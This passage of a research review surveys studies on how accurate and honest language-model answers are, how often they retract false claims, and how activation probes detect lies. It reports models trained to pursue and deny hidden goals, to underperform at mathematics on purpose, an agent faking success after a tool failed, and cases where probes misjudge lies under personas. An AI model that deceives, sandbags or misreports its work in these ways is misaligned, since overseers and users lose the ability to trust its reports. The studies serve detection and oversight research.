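When one side in a case introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side require any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Lawyers call this the rule of completeness, and it guards against people quoting only the part that helps them. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has covered spoken statements as well as written ones. The amendment also lets the court admit the missing part despite an objection that it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the court and offered to prove what it asserts.

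Suppose a lawyer shows a jury the sentence "Her 1911 prize was for physics" as evidence that a chatbot misinformed a customer. The other side could insist that the jury also see the correction. It would have a weaker case for including the sentence about Becquerel, because that sentence has no bearing on the prize.

The rule supports one part of the argument for the final-text standard, that a sentence on its own can misrepresent the text it came from. But it doesn't remove the first sentence from the evidence. The jury sees the mistake and the correction together, and if the customer acted before the correction arrived, the jury may still decide the case on the mistake. The rule also works only if the rest of the statement exists. If only "Her 1911 prize was for physics." has been written, the other side has nothing to add.

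### How factuality evaluations count a corrected claim

Automated factuality evaluations usually check a finished answer one claim at a time. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search collects evidence on each, and a second model decides whether the evidence supports it. The first model also has to rewrite each claim to stand alone, because a search for "it was for chemistry" would find nothing useful. This rewriting, called decontextualisation, could replace "it" with "Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize".

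Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to do this one sentence at a time. The model receives the user's question, the target sentence, and the two sentences on either side of it. It then works through four steps:

1. Decide whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Rewrite that part to stand alone, using only the question and the nearby sentences.
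3. Identify relationships that the claims must preserve, such as attribution, negation, cause and time.
4. Split the result into the smallest claims that still make sense separately.

For "Her 1911 prize was for physics.", the first step finds a checkable fact. The second replaces "Her 1911 prize" with "Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize". The third records the date, and the fourth leaves a single claim, which is false. In the next sentence, the second step works out what "it" refers to and drops the word "Correction", since that word is not part of any fact about Marie Curie. The fourth step then produces two claims. A careful application of the method to the whole answer would give this list:

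| Sentence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. | True |
| 2 | Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was for physics. | False |
| 3 | Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was for chemistry. | True |
| 3 | Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in physics came in 1903. | True |
| 4 | People often say that Marie Curie discovered radioactivity. | True, if the search finds people saying so |
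| 4 | Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. | True |

Magomere and colleagues require the original sentence to entail every claim taken from it, and they score the claims partly on whether they include all the necessary qualifiers. A model that shortened the first claim to "Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes" would lose marks for the missing qualifier. "Marie Curie discovered radioactivity" would break the entailment rule, because the fourth sentence only reports that people say it. If the model follows these rules, neither the qualified claim nor the attributed one counts as an error.

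Neither the four steps nor the criteria that Magomere and colleagues list for scoring claims include such a rule for retractions. When the model processes the second sentence, its input includes the correction, which falls within the next two sentences. But the second step uses nearby sentences to resolve references, and the correction doesn't change what anything in "Her 1911 prize was for physics." refers to. Followed literally, the steps extract the false claim and count it as an error.

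The table then contains five true claims out of six, a score of 83%. Without the third sentence, the score would have been three out of four, or 75%. The correction raises the score only because it adds two true claims. Two true claims about Curie's childhood would have raised it by the same amount without correcting the prize. To apply the final-text standard, an evaluator would have to remove the withdrawn claim from the list, which would give five out of five.

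The score also depends on how finely a method divides the text. Magomere and colleagues' method produced 8.14 claims on average in their tests, while an older method, FActScore, produced 22.92 with a model of the same size. One retracted error would lower the score by about 12% in a list of eight claims and by about 4% in a list of 23. Finer splitting also creates more chances to separate a claim from its qualification or attribution.

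One way to avoid that damage is to check whole sentences. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first filters out sentences with nothing to check, such as subjective comments and instructions. It judges a simple sentence as a unit. For a complicated one, it checks the connections between pairs of named things, such as a person and a discovery, using the full sentence as context. This preserves the phrases "people often say" and "in two different sciences".

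This method judges each sentence separately, and a single refuted connection is enough to refute a complicated sentence. It has no step in which a later sentence can change the verdict on an earlier one, so "Her 1911 prize was for physics" would remain an error after the correction, as it does under the every-statement standard.

A rule for retractions would also need a limit on how far ahead to look. Magomere and colleagues give their model two following sentences, while an earlier method, VeriScore, gives one. Either is enough to reach the correction in the Curie answer, but a correction at the end of a long answer would be out of range. Looking further ahead causes no delay once an answer is complete. During streaming, a checker that needed two following sentences could not judge "physics" until the answer's last sentence, about Becquerel, had ended.

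## Can dishonesty be recognised before the speaker has finished?

Honesty, unlike accuracy, depends on what the speaker believed at the time. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of lying from the philosopher Don Fallis, under which a speaker lies by stating something they believe to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026) that "lying" in everyday use usually also implies an intent to deceive, but their tests of lie detectors leave intent out.

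A lie is complete as soon as the speaker has made the claim. Retracting it later doesn't change what the speaker believed when making it, so the answer still contains a lie. A half-truth consists of true claims and misleads by what it leaves out. It is complete only when the speaker stops, because until then the speaker could still add the missing information.

Suppose three people write about Marie Curie. Anna knows that the 1911 prize was for chemistry, but writes "Her 1911 prize was for physics." She then loses her nerve and adds "Correction: it was for chemistry." Ben wants his readers to think that Curie won the 1903 physics prize alone. He writes "Curie won the 1903 physics prize", which is true, then changes his mind and adds "with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel". Clara writes exactly what Anna wrote, but she had misremembered the prize and looked it up between the two sentences.

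| Writer | Accurate if the text stops before the added words? | Honest if it stops there? | Accurate at the end, on the final-text standard? | Honest throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | No, she has lied | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No, he has misled | Yes | Yes, in what he conveyed |
| Clara | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Clara had found her mistake and kept quiet, she would have left readers with a claim she no longer believed. Her first sentence would still not be a lie, but her silence would become misleading, in the same way as Ben's, only once she had finished.

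Anna and Clara produced identical texts, so nobody could tell from the text alone which of them was lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with two language models. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. A probe on the models' activations separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.995.

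### What a language model can believe

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a working rule for belief. They count a model M as believing a statement s in a context C if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. C contains clear evidence for s, such as a search result.
2. C puts pressure on M to deny s, and M states s when the researchers remove only that pressure.
3. M does well on training text that it could predict only by treating s as true.

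An answer contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one statement s that the model M believes to be false, written Bel_M(¬s | C). To apply the belief condition, the researchers asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another letter.

C is everything that comes before the answer, including any private reasoning, so the rule judges the whole answer by what the model believed before its first word. This works for a short reply, but if Clara had looked up the prize partway through her answer and then repeated "physics", the rule would not have counted this as a lie. To judge an unfinished answer, we would have to ask what the speaker believed just before each claim.

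Training a model to say false things does not guarantee that it lies. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It might know that this is false, it might have come to believe it, or it might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

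The researchers trained their own models to reason privately about a secret and then deny it. One model "knows" that the user is a woman but denies this when asked. To check that the belief went beyond a memorised denial, the researchers asked for translations into French, where "I went" is "je suis allée" for a woman and "je suis allé" for a man. On new tasks like this, models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender 78% of the time. The researchers admit that the method is circular, because proving that a model disbelieves its own statement is already a form of lie detection. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody has found a way to detect.

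Role-play adds another difficulty, because a model can speak as a climate scientist or a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against the "default belief", the answer the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. By that measure, a model playing a flat-earther lies about the Earth even though it stays in character. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat the persona as part of the context. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona free users meet may "believe" it has no such goal.

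### Can the belief change before the answer ends?

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replayed pre-written conversations to a Gemma model. They had found a direction in the model's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. This separation stayed fairly stable for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model was conscious, so that factual answers registered as non-factual.

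The reversal could mean that the model's belief changed, or that it was playing along and encoded truth differently in that role. It happened over a whole conversation, which leaves more room for change than a single answer does. But under either explanation, a probe that reads the activations late may misclassify an early claim.

Asking the model about its earlier belief has a similar weakness. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game that ends with the user asking which number the model chose at the start. If the model never wrote a number down, its state up to that question is the same in every run, whichever number it then names. It therefore had no earlier choice to report, and its explanation may be a plausible story made up afterwards.

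### Signals before the lie

Some detectors work before the model has written any of its lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that a model instructed to lie "rehearses" candidate lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", while it processes the formatting tokens before the first word of its answer.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on statements with the last five tokens removed. They gave a model the same opening, such as "The blue whale is the…", once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Because the ending was missing, the probe learned to tell the two apart without relying on whether the statement came out true. Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of tokens, which ranged from the first five to nearly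 the whole response, explained 0.6%. This suggests that these probes detect a state that the instruction creates before the answer begins, which may be an intention to lie that exists before any lie has been told.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, came closest to scoring the same lie at several cut-off points. They put four reasoning models in five situations that rewarded deception, including a card game with bluffing and the sale of a defective car. No prompt told the models to deceive. The researchers cut the private reasoning after sentence k, sampled 50 continuations and calculated

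p(k) = (number of continuations that end in deception) / 50

In many runs, p(k) stayed level for a long time and then jumped. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, contained a jump of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next. On average, the first jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. Classifiers that used activations and attention patterns recognised these jumps in a situation left out of their training, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76, while those that used only the words did little better than guessing.

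The value p(k) is only a forecast of whether the finished message will deceive, and the labels it is based on don't account for what the model believed. In a maze game, for example, any advice that did not follow a shortest path counted as deceptive, even if the model had misjudged the route.

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on runs in which a Qwen3-14B agent met an obstacle, such as a broken tool, and later either reported the failure or faked success. They cut each run off at successive steps, all before the agent acted honestly or deceptively. The detectors' average AUC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten, but most detectors fell back to near chance at eleven. Only longer runs have an eleventh step, so the change in which runs were scored may explain part of this pattern.

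Neither study measures how the detector's score changes after the lie. To find out how soon after a lie a detector recognises it, researchers would have to score the same message at the end of the claim, a few words later and at the end of the answer.

### Reading the whole message

A probe can score every token, but its published accuracy is often based on the average score over the whole message. Cooney and colleagues tested such a probe on Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 trivia answers. The prompts encouraged the models either to be honest or to lie, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest. Guessing would score 0.5, and the averaging probe had a median of 0.84 across 31 open-weight models.

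Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on models that had learned in training to lie without instruction. Its median balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to guessing, from 0.85 on prompted lies by comparable models. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores therefore still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold for flagging a lie, which had been set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models.

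In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also averaged activations over the response, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One simple probe reached an AUC of 0.84 when the model had to convince a user of something false about itself. Its AUC was 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, which means it usually ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers.

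Von Klinski and colleagues instead read the activations at the end-of-turn token. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.98 on one-sentence answers from Llama 3.3 70B, but this figure applies only to finished messages because the token doesn't exist until the message is over. An averaging probe could in principle update its average as the text appears, but these results don't show how accurate it would be halfway through.

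### Asking "Did you lie?"

Another approach is to let the model finish, ask it whether it lied, and apply a probe to its activations as it answers yes or no. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on models that lied and then confessed, and on models that lied and then denied it, so it does not depend on the reply being true. On Varied Deception, where half of the lying prompts included an instruction to keep lying if challenged, the median balanced accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.79 when the model was asked instead whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful.

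On the models with trained secrets, the follow-up probe's score fell to 0.65. The averaging probe scored 0.52, but both had an AUC of 0.75, so the follow-up probe may have done better mainly because its threshold was better placed. A separate language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

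Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on many of the same models with more training data and larger probes. They trained the probes on 163,016 labelled conversations. To test a model, they filled in both "Yes" and "No" after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the two scores. On five of eight models with hidden goals, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that the last model may not have believed it had the goal when asked.

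A control experiment used no probe and only compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". Its median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So for these models, much of the success may come from the question rather than the probe.

A system could judge an unfinished answer by copying it, ending the copy there and adding "Did you lie?". Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar with agents, asking after each completed step of a task. This would work less well in the middle of a sentence. If the full sentence is "She discovered radioactivity, people often say", a copy that ends after "radioactivity" contains a claim the writer never made.

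### Obedience and role-play

A probe can score well without detecting lies if something else in its training data always accompanies them. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and their own on 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers were given in personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each false answer followed a persona prompt and each true one followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt.

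In a further test, the model had to give a wrong answer to obey an instruction. The task was to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the options were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
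|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions, averaged over the response | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues, at the end-of-turn token | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to answer falsely, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its result under the shared persona prompt is more impressive, because it had not been trained on personas. But obedience cannot fully explain the failures, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt.

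*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can learn the wrong thing from correct labels. A model is given a secret bit t, either 0 or 1, and should report t to an ally and 1 − t to a rival. The truth and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, so training a probe only on those trials cannot teach it which one to track. The two are opposites on rival trials, so a probe with an AUC of A for the truth there must have an AUC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

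A Gemma 2 9B model lied to the rival every time about a bit stated in its prompt. On these trials, a probe trained only on trials with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth, meaning that it ranked true and false values almost exactly backwards. Both this probe and one trained on both kinds of trial read the activations just before the model's one-token answer, so a probe can make this error before any of the answer appears. The second probe scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had lost track of the truth. However, the second probe may only have found a copy of the bit from the prompt, which is weaker evidence of what the model believed.

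### Half-truths

The definition that Hollinsworth and colleagues use excludes statements that are true but misleading. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) indicates how much this exclusion matters. A detector had an AUC of 0.98 on deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B. It separated replies written under an instruction to deceive from truthful ones almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished uninstructed deceptive replies from truthful ones. The uninstructed replies misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. One disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and their scores differed by less than 0.01. It is debatable whether the detector or the label is wrong in such a case.

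Moustafa and colleagues had the same trouble with labels. They began with outright fabrications because the full truth behind an omission or an exaggeration is often unavailable. Merrill and Srivastava avoided this problem in their car sale by giving the seller a fixed list of defects and counting the seller as deceptive for concealing or playing down any of them. A monitor with that list could flag a false denial as soon as the seller made it. It could record each defect the seller mentioned, but could not classify the rest as concealed until the seller had finished.

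## How often does an answer recover from a false start?

An answer that contains a false claim can still meet the final-text standard, but only if the model retracts the claim before the answer ends. Let r be the share of false claims that a model retracts in this way. If a checker finds a false claim in an unfinished answer and predicts that it will still stand at the end, the prediction is right with probability 1 − r. If r is 0.02, a system that treats this early verdict as final would be wrong one time in fifty. If r is 0.5, it would be wrong half the time, and a filter that cut the answer off at the false claim would prevent a correction in those cases.

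Under the every-statement standard, the recovery rate r makes no difference, because a false statement counts against the answer even if the model later corrects it. The rate depends on whether the user or the model starts the correction. A user who replies "Are you sure?" gives the model a second turn, but a reader of a streamed answer needs to know how often the model corrects itself without prompting.

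### Retraction without a prompt

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured r for wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One kind gives a profession and a birthplace, as in "Name a politician who was born in New York City". The other gives a parent, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson". The method has four steps:

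1. The model answers the question, for example with "Hillary Clinton".
2. The researchers ask the model separately where Clinton was born and what her profession is.
3. They keep the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradict it. A model that places Clinton's birth in Chicago has the knowledge it needs to reject her as an answer.
4. They put the answer back after the original question, as the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue from there.

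A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then judged whether the continuation retracted the answer. It agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples. The definition was generous, since a continuation only had to acknowledge that the answer did not fit the question. For example, a model asked for a football manager born in Sydney could name Guus Hiddink and add that he was born in Melbourne, near Sydney. That counted as a retraction, although a hurried reader might miss it and Hiddink was born in the Netherlands.

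The researchers report two measures:

recall = (wrong answers retracted) / (all wrong answers)

precision = (wrong answers retracted) / (all answers retracted)

Recall is the rate r for this selected group of errors. Low precision would mean that the model often takes back correct answers.

| Model | Recall, birthplace questions | Precision | Recall, parent questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
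| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

For the birthplace questions, these percentages mean that Llama retracted 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones. Across the table, a verdict of "false" on the opening words would have been correct under the final-text standard in 74% to 98.5% of cases.

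The rate varies, however, with the wording of the question, the method of choosing tokens and the size of the model. Changing the birthplace question to "Can you name…?" raised Llama's recall to 46%, while adding "Just name one" lowered it to 6%. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the most likely one gave a recall of 31%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 retracted 53% of its wrong answers, with a precision of 91%.

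Some answers end too soon for a retraction. Llama stopped straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, recall rose from 26% to 57%. On the parent questions it stayed at about 14%, probably because a sentence beginning "Hillary Clinton is" often goes on to mention where she comes from, which contradicts the wrong answer, but seldom mentions her parents. Stopping early cannot explain every missing retraction, because Qwen and Olmo almost never stopped after the name on the birthplace questions and still retracted fewer than one wrong answer in seven.

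These figures probably overstate r for errors in general. The researchers left out wrong answers that the model could not recognise as wrong, and a model is presumably less likely to retract those. On the other hand, the three models date from 2024, and the study excluded reasoning models, which the researchers say often retract answers.

### What the model believes as it answers

A model that has the knowledge to reject its answer might still represent the answer as right at that moment, or it might represent it as wrong but not retract it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 short answers, half right and half wrong, to questions from public datasets. They then applied the probes to the activations just after the models' own answers.

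The probes predicted whether a model would retract its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. A low score, meaning that the activations resembled those after a wrong answer, tended to come before a retraction. So a model can state Clinton's birthplace correctly in one conversation and treat her as a right answer to the New York question in another. If the probes measure belief, most of these unretracted errors are honest mistakes, like Clara's first sentence about the 1911 prize, rather than lies like Anna's.

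Ordinary uncertainty did not explain the retractions. Three measures of it, such as how often the model gave the same answer when asked five times, predicted retraction with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

They then changed the activations directly. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations after wrong answers (h⁻) from the average after right ones (h⁺), which gives a direction v:

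v = h⁺ − h⁻

Researchers changed the activations h at the last token of a new answer, adding αv to strengthen belief in the answer or subtracting αv to weaken it, where α sets the size of the change. On the birthplace questions, weakening belief raised Llama's retraction recall from 26% to 93%, and strengthening it cut recall to less than 1%. This is good evidence that the direction v affects retraction and is not just correlated with it.

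But weakening belief did not make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Precision fell to 52%, which means Llama also took back about 87% of its right answers. A mistaken retraction such as "that is not the correct answer" is a false claim, so those answers would fail both standards of accuracy.

Training worked better. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples that ended in "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", its recall on the birthplace questions rose to 85%, with a precision of 78%. It also retracted about 24% of its right answers, up from 3%. The original belief probes tracked correctness more closely after training, which suggests that the model had learned to judge its answers better and not just to repeat a phrase.

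The same direction had some effect on mathematics. The researchers took 188 of Llama's wrong solutions to school-level word problems and changed the activations around the first wrong token. Weakening belief led to the right final answer in 38% of cases. Strengthening it should not have helped, but it led to the right answer in 18%. The difference of 20 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of weakening belief.

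### When somebody asks for a check

Models correct more of their errors when a person or program tells them to recheck their answers, but they also change some right answers to wrong ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark of self-correction, applied two checking methods to answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. One method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers but made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. The other corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong.

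Whether such a check helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, and m the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − am

With c = 0.408 and m = 0.075, the check raises accuracy by about 12 points for a model that is right 60% of the time, but lowers it by about 3 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The check stops helping once the model is right 84% of the time, assuming c and m stay the same as the questions get easier.

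In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own solutions, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer answers had been right to begin with. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the models repeated 56%.

The length limit on a reply also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied models whose users had challenged their answers. It used probes trained only on wrong answers to predict whether a model would change its answer. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the probes also predicted whether a model would abandon a right answer, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.69, which suggests a general tendency to give way. With 1,024 tokens, the AUC for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, fell to between 0.41 and 0.49, so the signs that it would correct a wrong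 answer no longer predicted that it would abandon a right one.

It is less clear whether stronger models recover more often. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models' errors were deeper. But in Yang and Jia's test, the larger Llama retracted twice as often as the smaller one. Both results can be true, since Yang and Jia kept only errors that each model could recognise, which excludes the deeper ones.

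### Breaking and repairing a continuation

Researchers can also test how persistent an error is by interfering with the model as it writes. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave a small Qwen model 61 openings and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 of the openings, the model produced at least two right and two wrong continuations. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to Naypyidaw in some runs and Yangon in others. In nearly all the cases examined, the right and wrong runs diverged at the first token the model wrote.

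Fourteen of the openings contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". In one run the model objected that the Amazon does not flow through Europe, while in another it described the river's effect on the climate. Across these fourteen openings, 94 of 280 continuations were right, or 34%. For an opening that credited Marie Curie with discovering penicillin, 5 of 20 were right. These figures are only loosely a recovery rate, because the model had not written the falsehoods itself. The scoring also relied on keywords, so a continuation could count as right without retracting anything.

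The main experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the outcome changes. Akarlar paired a correct run with an incorrect run that had the same opening, copied the activations at one token and one layer, and let the second run continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials for each of the model's 28 layers.

| Direction of the copy | Success at the best layer | Average over all layers |
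|---|---|---|
| Wrong run into right run (corruption) | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Right run into wrong run (repair) | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that a false continuation is easy to enter and hard to leave. But longer patches repaired it more often. At one layer, the success rate rose from 12.5% with a patch at one token to 33.3% with patches at four consecutive tokens.

However, the gap between corruption and repair may have a simpler explanation. When Akarlar reran the same openings without any patch, only 10.4% of the runs were right. A patch that only made the model start over would therefore turn most right runs into something else and seldom repair a wrong one. The experiment had controls for repair, including activations from an unrelated opening, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, but it had no such controls for corruption. The 87.5% corruption rate may therefore largely reflect how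 rarely this model gets these openings right. The repair rate is also the highest from any of 28 layers, and with so few trials its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 53%.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), a second patching study, supports the weaker conclusion that a single repair seldom works. It copied activations from correct runs into incorrect ones, one layer at a time, and reports a null result for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. In the late layers of the largest models tested, an incorrect run gave the wrong token up to about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. These results don't show whether patching several layers together would have worked.

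Both experiments test whether the continuation ends up right, which is closest to the final-text standard. Neither measures how often a model recovers by itself, because the researchers intervened in both.

### Recovery in long reasoning

Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, and often change course partway through with phrases such as "Wait, no". Lu and colleagues built a detector that follows such a passage sentence by sentence. Two of their three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are ordinary chat models that reasoned in steps, and the third is a small DeepSeek model trained to reason.

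A label of 1 marks a bad step or a bad prefix, and the prefix label can return to 0 if later sentences correct the reasoning. For each sentence t, one probe estimates the step label as a score sₜ. A second probe uses sₜ as one of its inputs to produce a score pₜ for the prefix. Both probes use a weighted average of the sentence's activations, in which the last token has about 2.7 times the weight of the first.

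The prefix probe learns by minimising the sum of two losses, with a constant λ that sets the weight of the second:

L = L_anchor + λ L_sync

L_anchor is the usual penalty for a score that differs from its label, averaged over the T sentences, with extra weight on the last one. L_sync penalises the prefix probe for ignoring an alarm from the step probe:

L_sync = Σₜ max(0, sₜ − pₜ)² × sₜ²

A sentence with a step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.6² × 0.9², or about 0.29. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.004, so low step scores have little effect. If the step score is 0.1 and the prefix score is 0.8, the penalty is zero.

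The table gives the AUCs for each kind of judgment.

| Model | Is this sentence wrong? | Has the reasoning gone wrong? (averaged over steps) | The same question at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The first column fits the every-statement standard, since a sentence that introduces an error keeps its label whatever follows. The AUCs in the last column measure how well the detector recognises a wrong result once the reasoning is complete, because the researchers required each chain's last prefix label to match its final answer, with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

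For Llama and Qwen, the detector did worse at the last step than on average. This may be partly because errors are rarer early in a chain, so a score that merely rose with length would rank many prefixes correctly. That advantage disappears when every prefix compared is a complete chain.

The middle column is harder to interpret because the annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told whether the final answer was right before it labelled any steps. It had to find where the reasoning went wrong if the answer was wrong, and check whether the reasoning had corrected itself if the answer was right. The label on an early step could therefore depend on later steps.

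The filtering was narrower than the phrase "severe logical epiphany" suggests. It removed chains with contradictory labels, where the prefix label switched from bad to good at a sentence that was itself labelled wrong, typically after at least five bad prefixes in a row. Even sudden switches stayed in the data if they happened at a correct sentence. The filter could still have discarded a chain that reached the right answer through one last mistake.

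### Suspicion that outlasts the error

Lu and colleagues observed that the prefix score can rise quickly after an error but falls only after several sound sentences. In one example, the model is asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It correctly identifies René Descartes, and after 15 sentences the prefix score is only 0.22. The answer then digresses to Descartes's birthplace, confuses France with the Netherlands and includes an invented city called "Herveyn". The score reaches 0.77 within two sentences and later rises to 0.88.

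At step 22 the model returns to the question, and it soon gives the right dates, 1596 to 1650. The labels mark the reasoning as recovered from step 22, but the detector's score falls slowly, from 0.87 to 0.71 over eight sentences. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the alarm would still have been on when the model gave its correct answer.

It is debatable whether the detector was wrong. The model changed the subject without ever withdrawing what it had written about the Netherlands or Herveyn. Its reasoning therefore fails both the final-text standard and the every-statement standard, even though its final answer is right. The prefix labels follow a looser rule, which counts reasoning as recovered when it is back on a path to the right answer.

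In a contrasting example, a puzzle about the order of five golfers, the model declared two compatible clues inconsistent at step 12, and the prefix score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52. The reasoning was labeled wrong only at step 24, when the contradictions became obvious. The model's final answer was marked wrong under the answer key, although it only repeated one of the clues. The early alarm counted as false under the labels, even though the mistake at step 12 justified it.

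The evidence for the slow fall comes from a few such examples, and training may have contributed to the slowness. L_sync pushes the prefix score up when it is below the step score, but only L_anchor can push it down when it is above. Whatever the cause, a lagging detector makes errors look more permanent than they are. To measure recovery, researchers would have to sample many continuations from the first bad step and count how many end in a correct answer.

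### Training a model to repair its claims

Some systems are designed to correct false starts. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a design in which a very small model writes the opening words immediately and a larger model in the cloud continues. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default adds one sentence that begins with "Correction:". The designers made this step explicit because they did not expect the larger model to recover reliably without instructions.

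In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to repair its own claims. The model wrote long factual answers with about 65 checkable details each, about 15 of them unsupported. Two probes, much like those of Obeso and colleagues, find each detail and estimate how likely it is to be false. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model in a separate context to decide whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and to write a short passage doing so. The system can then insert that passage into the answer, and the model continues from there.

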